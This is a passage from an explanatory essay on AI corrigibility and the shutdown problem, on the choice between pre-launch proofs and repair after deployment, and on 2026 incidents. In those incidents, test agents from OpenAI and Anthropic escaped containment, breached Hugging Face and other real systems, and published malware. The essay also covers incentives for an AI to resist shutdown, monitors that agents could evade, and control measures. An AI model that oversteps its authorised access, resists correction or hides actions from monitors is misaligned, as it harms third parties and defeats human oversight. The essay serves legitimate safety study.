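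The grid's engineers also fix a problem and continue, which is sensible in their case. They can usually trace an alarm to a physical cause, such as the solar panels, and check that the patch removes it. The controller doesn't work against the monitor, and an undetected fault may cause a blackout but not a permanent loss of control. Yudkowsky's rule makes sense where developers can't tell whether they have fixed the cause, and where even one undetected failure is unacceptable.

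Other people in the thread argued for using several imperfect safeguards at once, since an AI would have to get past all of them. That helps if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an AI much cleverer than its makers might find a weakness they all shared, in which case ten safeguards would protect little better than one.

A tripwire also has to survive the AI's changes to itself. If being halted means that the AI achieves less of its goal, it has a reason to leave the tripwire out of the next version. To prevent this, its goal would have to make it prefer being suspended and examined to continuing, in exactly the right circumstances. Yudkowsky called this a "hard open problem".

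### The shutdown problem

MIRI's researchers later studied the problem in its simplest form, an AI with an off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI **corrigible** if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite its incentives to resist. Their example is a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a later paper on the subject, lists what they wanted from the AI. It should

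- shut down when someone presses the button,
- not prevent anyone from pressing it,
- not cause anyone to press it,
- make sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too, and
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

It is surprisingly hard to write a utility function that meets all these requirements. Suppose the laboratory's AI expects 100 points if it keeps working. There is a 50% chance that the engineers will press the button, and the AI can disable the button or trick someone into pressing it, but would lose 1 point for doing either. Let R be the number of points it gets for shutting down after a press.

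| R | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Trick someone into pressing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 99 | −1 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 99 | 199 |

If R is 0, the AI disables the button, and if R is 200, it gets someone to press it even though nothing is wrong. It leaves the button alone only if R is between 98 and 102, and if interfering lost it no points, R would have to be exactly 100. The engineers can't set R that precisely. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* explains that they can't foresee the AI's best plans, so they don't know how many points those plans are worth. If the AI later finds a plan worth 500 points, an R of 100 is far too low.

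#### Paying the AI for what it loses

Stuart Armstrong proposed letting the AI calculate the payment. Let U_X be the score for its normal goal and U_Y the score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets U_X. If someone does, it gets U_Y + θ, where

θ = (best expected U_X) − (best expected U_Y).

If a clean shutdown is worth 10 points and continued work is worth 100, θ is 90. The AI then expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by disabling it or by getting someone to press it. If the AI finds a plan worth 500 points, it has to recalculate θ, which becomes 490.

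The method is known as utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the condition that the AI should *want* to preserve the button, even if it can rewrite itself. Indifference doesn't achieve this. Suppose maintaining the button's wiring lowers the AI's score by 1 point. If nobody presses the button, the AI ends up with 99 points instead of 100. If somebody does, the compensation brings it up to what it would have had without the press, which is also 99. The AI loses a point either way, so it lets the wiring decay. For the same reason, if a successor without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the AI will build that one.

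An indifferent AI also has no reason to make sure that it receives the engineers' instructions correctly. And to specify U_Y, the engineers have to define a proper shutdown. An AI that runs a city's hospitals can do great harm by simply stopping, and the grid has a backup controller because the same is true there.

*Corrigibility* calls the problem "wide-open" because no proposal had met every requirement. LessWrong describes Armstrong's proposal as the first attempt to solve it, and as unsuccessful.

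#### Later attempts

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the difficulty into a theorem in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it. If an agent prefers some prospect in which its shutdown button is not pressed to some prospect in which it is, the agent will reliably prevent the press when it can. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself.

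The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares only about the results of tampering, not the tampering itself. Some proposed solutions therefore give the agent a direct dislike of interfering with the button. Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would rather do its work well than badly in any given lifespan, but has no preference between a long life and a short one. Thornley has proved that, under further conditions, it ignores the probabilities of the different lifespans when choosing what to do. The proof does not show whether training can reliably produce such agents.

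Another approach relies on the AI's uncertainty about what people want. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that such an AI can have a reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of costing them 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is −2 points. If it lets a person stop the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is 6, so it prefers to ask.

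But the AI has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9. If the person also wrongly stops 3% of good plans, asking is worth only about 9.6, and the AI does better by ignoring the person. More basically, *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the argument requires an AI that is already trying to do what people want. The AI that closes hospitals isn't uncertain about its goal, so the argument gives it no reason to accept correction. The paper proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates.

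A solution to the shutdown problem would change the pre-launch plan, because people could then launch an AI with a wrong goal and still correct it. The proof would have to cover the AI's willingness to be corrected as well as its goal. Specifying that willingness is a narrower task than specifying everything people value, but as the wiring example shows, it is easy to get slightly wrong.

### How much repair is enough

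A small model makes it possible to compare one proof with many repairable certificates. Suppose that each of n updates has a probability p of carrying a fault that will do irrecoverable harm unless people repair it. Let r be the share of faults that they repair in time. The chance that an update carries a fault and nobody repairs it is then p(1 − r), so the chance of at least one irrecoverable error is

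1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

With r at 0, this is the compounding formula behind Yudkowsky's case for a proof. The table uses an illustrative p of 1%.

| Share of faults repaired in time | Risk after 200 updates | Risk after 2,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 87% | practically certain |
| 90% | 18% | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2% |

Repairing errors after deployment has the same effect as making each update safer. It greatly reduces the total risk, but the risk still adds up over successive updates. If the number of updates grows tenfold, the share of errors that go unrepaired has to fall to a tenth to keep the total about the same. At any fixed repair rate r below 100%, an endless series of updates will eventually bring an error that nobody repairs.

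Let q be the chance that a single pre-launch proof is wrong in a way that nobody can repair. All the updates share this risk, so it doesn't grow with their number. For 200 updates with p at 1%, certificates are safer than the proof if people repair more than about 65% of faults in time when q is 50%, about 95% when q is 10%, and about 99.5% when q is 1%.

Nobody can estimate q, because nobody has written such a proof, but the record of verified software doesn't suggest that q would be small. Fonseca and colleagues found a specification error in two of the three systems they studied, both far easier to specify than a goal for an AI that acts everywhere. Remedies for a wrong goal, such as a Last Judge or a working shutdown button, would lower the risk as repair does. If one of them caught half of all mistakes, a q of 10% would fall to about 5%.

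The model treats r as one number, which favors certificates. People might repair nearly every fault that sets off a monitor and almost none of those that come from a poor specification. Suppose a tenth of all faults are silent, meaning they set off no monitor, and nobody ever catches them. Even if people repair 99.9% of the others, the overall r is just under 90%, and the risk after 200 updates is about 18%. Better monitors and faster backups would hardly change that figure, but it would fall if people found silent faults through sabotage tests, complaints from the public and reviews of F by people who didn't write it.

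The model also treats the faults as independent, but one bug in the verifier can affect all 200 certificates. If there is a 1% chance of such a bug and nobody notices it in time, the risk when r is 99% rises from 2% to about 3%. The chance of a shared bug acts like a small q within the per-deployment plan.

The two plans' errors may also differ in how much harm they cause. An irrecoverable error on one grid could kill people in a blackout, while an AI that acts everywhere could do irrecoverable harm worldwide. An 18% chance of the blackout may be preferable to a 5% chance of the worldwide harm.

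None of these figures for r would hold for a system that resists repair. The grid controller maps measurements to commands and doesn't plan around its operators. But Dalrymple's gatekeeper approach is also meant for AI far more capable than people, which might learn to behave well only while monitored, or to keep control from passing to the backup. The repaired share could then fall towards zero for every later update, and the risk would return to the value in the top row of the table. Certificates for such a system would also have to cover its corrigibility, so both plans face the shutdown problem.

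## Whether a check at deployment comes too late

Repair works only if a faulty system does little harm before anyone checks it and people notice the fault while they can still undo the damage. Per-deployment certification assumes both. Yudkowsky rejects the second assumption for any AI capable enough to take control from people, and events in 2026 cast doubt on the first for existing AI systems.

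### The first critical try

In his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of capability. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. He expects a failure at that level to kill everyone, so nobody would be left to try again.

He thinks science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries. But he expects safety researchers to be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try. Neural networks relied on the sigmoid, a smooth function, for decades before researchers learned that a much simpler one worked better. He also thinks practice on weak systems has limited value, because some problems won't appear until an AI is dangerous.

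Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, traces the book's basic story to writings mostly from 2005 to 2008. In that story, any values people give an AI become unrecognisable as it rapidly improves itself.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

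A made-up example shows how much depends on the second claim. Suppose that a very powerful AI could go wrong in 20 separate ways, and that each one its makers haven't fixed has a 30% chance of being fatal. If they learn nothing beforehand, the first critical try succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If weaker systems reveal 18 of the problems and the makers fix them, the probability is 0.7², or 49%. The makers still get only one try, but practice has made success about 600 times as likely. All the remaining risk comes from the two problems that weaker systems never revealed, which are the kind Yudkowsky worries about.

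It is hard to find out in advance how many such problems there are. In an older exchange with Christiano, archived on Arbital, Yudkowsky said he was mainly nervous about whether their disagreement could be tested before the "mission-critical stage". If both of them predict that weak systems will behave well, seeing that happen doesn't show which of them is right.

Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calls the first two parts of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience, but he wasn't persuaded of its thesis because he thinks it fails to address crucial counterarguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes Shlegeris's doubts to his expectation that the world will change in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence. Those changes could include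 a period when AI systems are very capable but people can still stop them. Such systems would fail in instructive ways and could do some of the safety research.

That reply holds only if the period lasts long enough. The discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes a scenario in which AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence once it can do research by itself. Developers would have to stop at a system that can do research but isn't yet much more competent than people. Years of steady progress wouldn't show that the last step will be small.

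### Harm before release

Developers test how well a new model can break into computers so that they know what safeguards it needs. They usually switch off some protections for these tests because those would hide what the model can do. OpenAI was running such tests on several models in July 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) in the tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets. The company detected the attack through its own monitoring. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. They published the disclosure on 16 July, before they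 knew whose AI was responsible.

OpenAI's security staff received an alert about their own network on 19 July and began stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity.

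The warning signs had appeared much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access by an agent to 26 May. A team inside the company noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July problems didn't know how significant it was. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service. Engineers fixed the weakness they knew about, rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted the tests. Agents regained internet access the same day.

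So OpenAI's engineers repaired the wrong thing, a fault in one service, before they understood what the agents were doing with it. Yudkowsky's rule about tripwires was meant to prevent this mistake, in which developers remove a symptom and carry on.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Among 141,006 runs it found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines before the hosting site automatically removed it about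 an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A certificate for the tests could have contained the same error, since "no internet access" would have been part of the world model M. When the models saw signs that their targets were real, an older one continued its attack, while the newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against reading much into the three incidents, which weren't a controlled comparison.

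An AI agent also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report about it on 10 September.

| Incident | Start | Discovery or report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July | At least 12 weeks |
| First unauthorised internet access at OpenAI | 26 May | One team at OpenAI in late May, wider investigation from 19 July | Up to 5 days, about 8 weeks |
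| Medicare portal | 18 June | Report to the government, 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Up to 5 days, 9 days |
| Internet access during OpenAI training | 20 September | OpenAI's monitors | Within 15 minutes |

The last row describes a separate incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access during training. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

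### What the incidents are evidence for

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence against relying on a check only at deployment. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the breach, so a release rule would not have covered that model. The harm came from the tests that were supposed to provide evidence for a safe release.

Supporters of certification can answer that a test is also a deployment whenever the system could affect the outside world, so the certificate would cover the test. F would require that nothing outside the test environment changes, and T would end when the test does. This is consistent with their plan, but it moves the check much earlier and requires many more certificates. It also leaves the grid controller's engineers with an easier job than the AI companies, because few people would connect an untested controller to the real grid.

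Supporters of repair can point out that people contained the Hugging Face breach and that the harm was limited. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected. After OpenAI extended its monitoring, the time it took to investigate unauthorised internet access also fell, from about eight weeks for the first case in May to minutes in September. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published its failure. This is the sort of learning Christiano expects from weaker systems.

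Some of it happened before July. In a post about long-running agents, published the week it disclosed the breach, OpenAI said that it had built tests from real incidents and that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in production. But it hadn't applied all of its existing safeguards to internal tests, where the risk was highest. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

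The main evidence that OpenAI would now catch such a breach comes from running its new monitors over the recorded activity. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make them better at spotting this behaviour. The September incident is a fairer test because it was new, but it is only one case.

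Faster agents would also leave less time to respond. OpenAI's rules give the people who receive a severe alert 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. In July that would have left more than a day to spare. Agents that worked thirty times as fast would have gone from escape to breach in about an hour, just as those 30 minutes ran out. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

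The monitors also depend on reading what a model is thinking. In July the agents wrote out their plans in plain words. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A method that improves with practice on today's models could therefore be weakest on a more capable future model, where it matters most.

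These incidents don't refute the argument about the first critical try, because people could still switch off every system involved and so had a second try. They do weaken the claim that dangerous behaviour will stay hidden until it is too late, since a team at OpenAI saw signs of it about six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Christiano's reply depends on developers acting on warning signs in weaker systems, and in this case OpenAI didn't do so until after the harm.

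These cases also shouldn't be used to calculate the share of faults that get repaired. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but any such count leaves out the cases nobody has found.

### Safety cases for a training run

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. After the incident on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

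On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that the check comes before the harm. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

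The guidelines ask developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to have strong models attack the test environments to find gaps, and to keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

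*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already included training and fine-tuning in the development work that a safety case might have to justify. But covering training is an unusual use of safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie to deployment in a given context. At the start of a training run the finished system doesn't exist, and each training step changes the model. The argument therefore has to be mostly about the barriers that contain the model and the people and programs that monitor it.

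A safety case for training resembles the pre-launch proof only in that both have to cover versions that nobody has seen. It makes a much weaker claim, since it doesn't cover what goals the model will have, and it rests on tests, attempted break-ins and monitoring records rather than a proof. Formal verification might help most with the walls, because they are ordinary software, like the firewall that Dalrymple wanted to verify. But as Anthropic's tests showed, the engineers would still need to know what was connected to what.

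#### Holding models back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it holds such models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. In this case a check before release worked, since the tests found a problem and the company acted on it, though the same company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

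A company can also change such standards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. A revised version took effect in February 2026, before the incidents came to light. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the revision dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies on published plans and risk reports, and it offers no proofs either.

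Anthropic has still slowed down in practice. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the company temporarily halted training after its three incidents. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

#### What has changed since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the new environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says it relies heavily on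 containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Outside checks have been narrower. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which Shlegeris leads, to investigate the July breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May and June. In October, after a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the two organisations reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

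By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to cross a set threshold, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman believe that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

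Of all these responses, this one comes closest to answering Yudkowsky. If thresholds divide a large jump into small steps, developers get practice at every step, and the last one differs less from those before it. This works only with a good measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach a threshold. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
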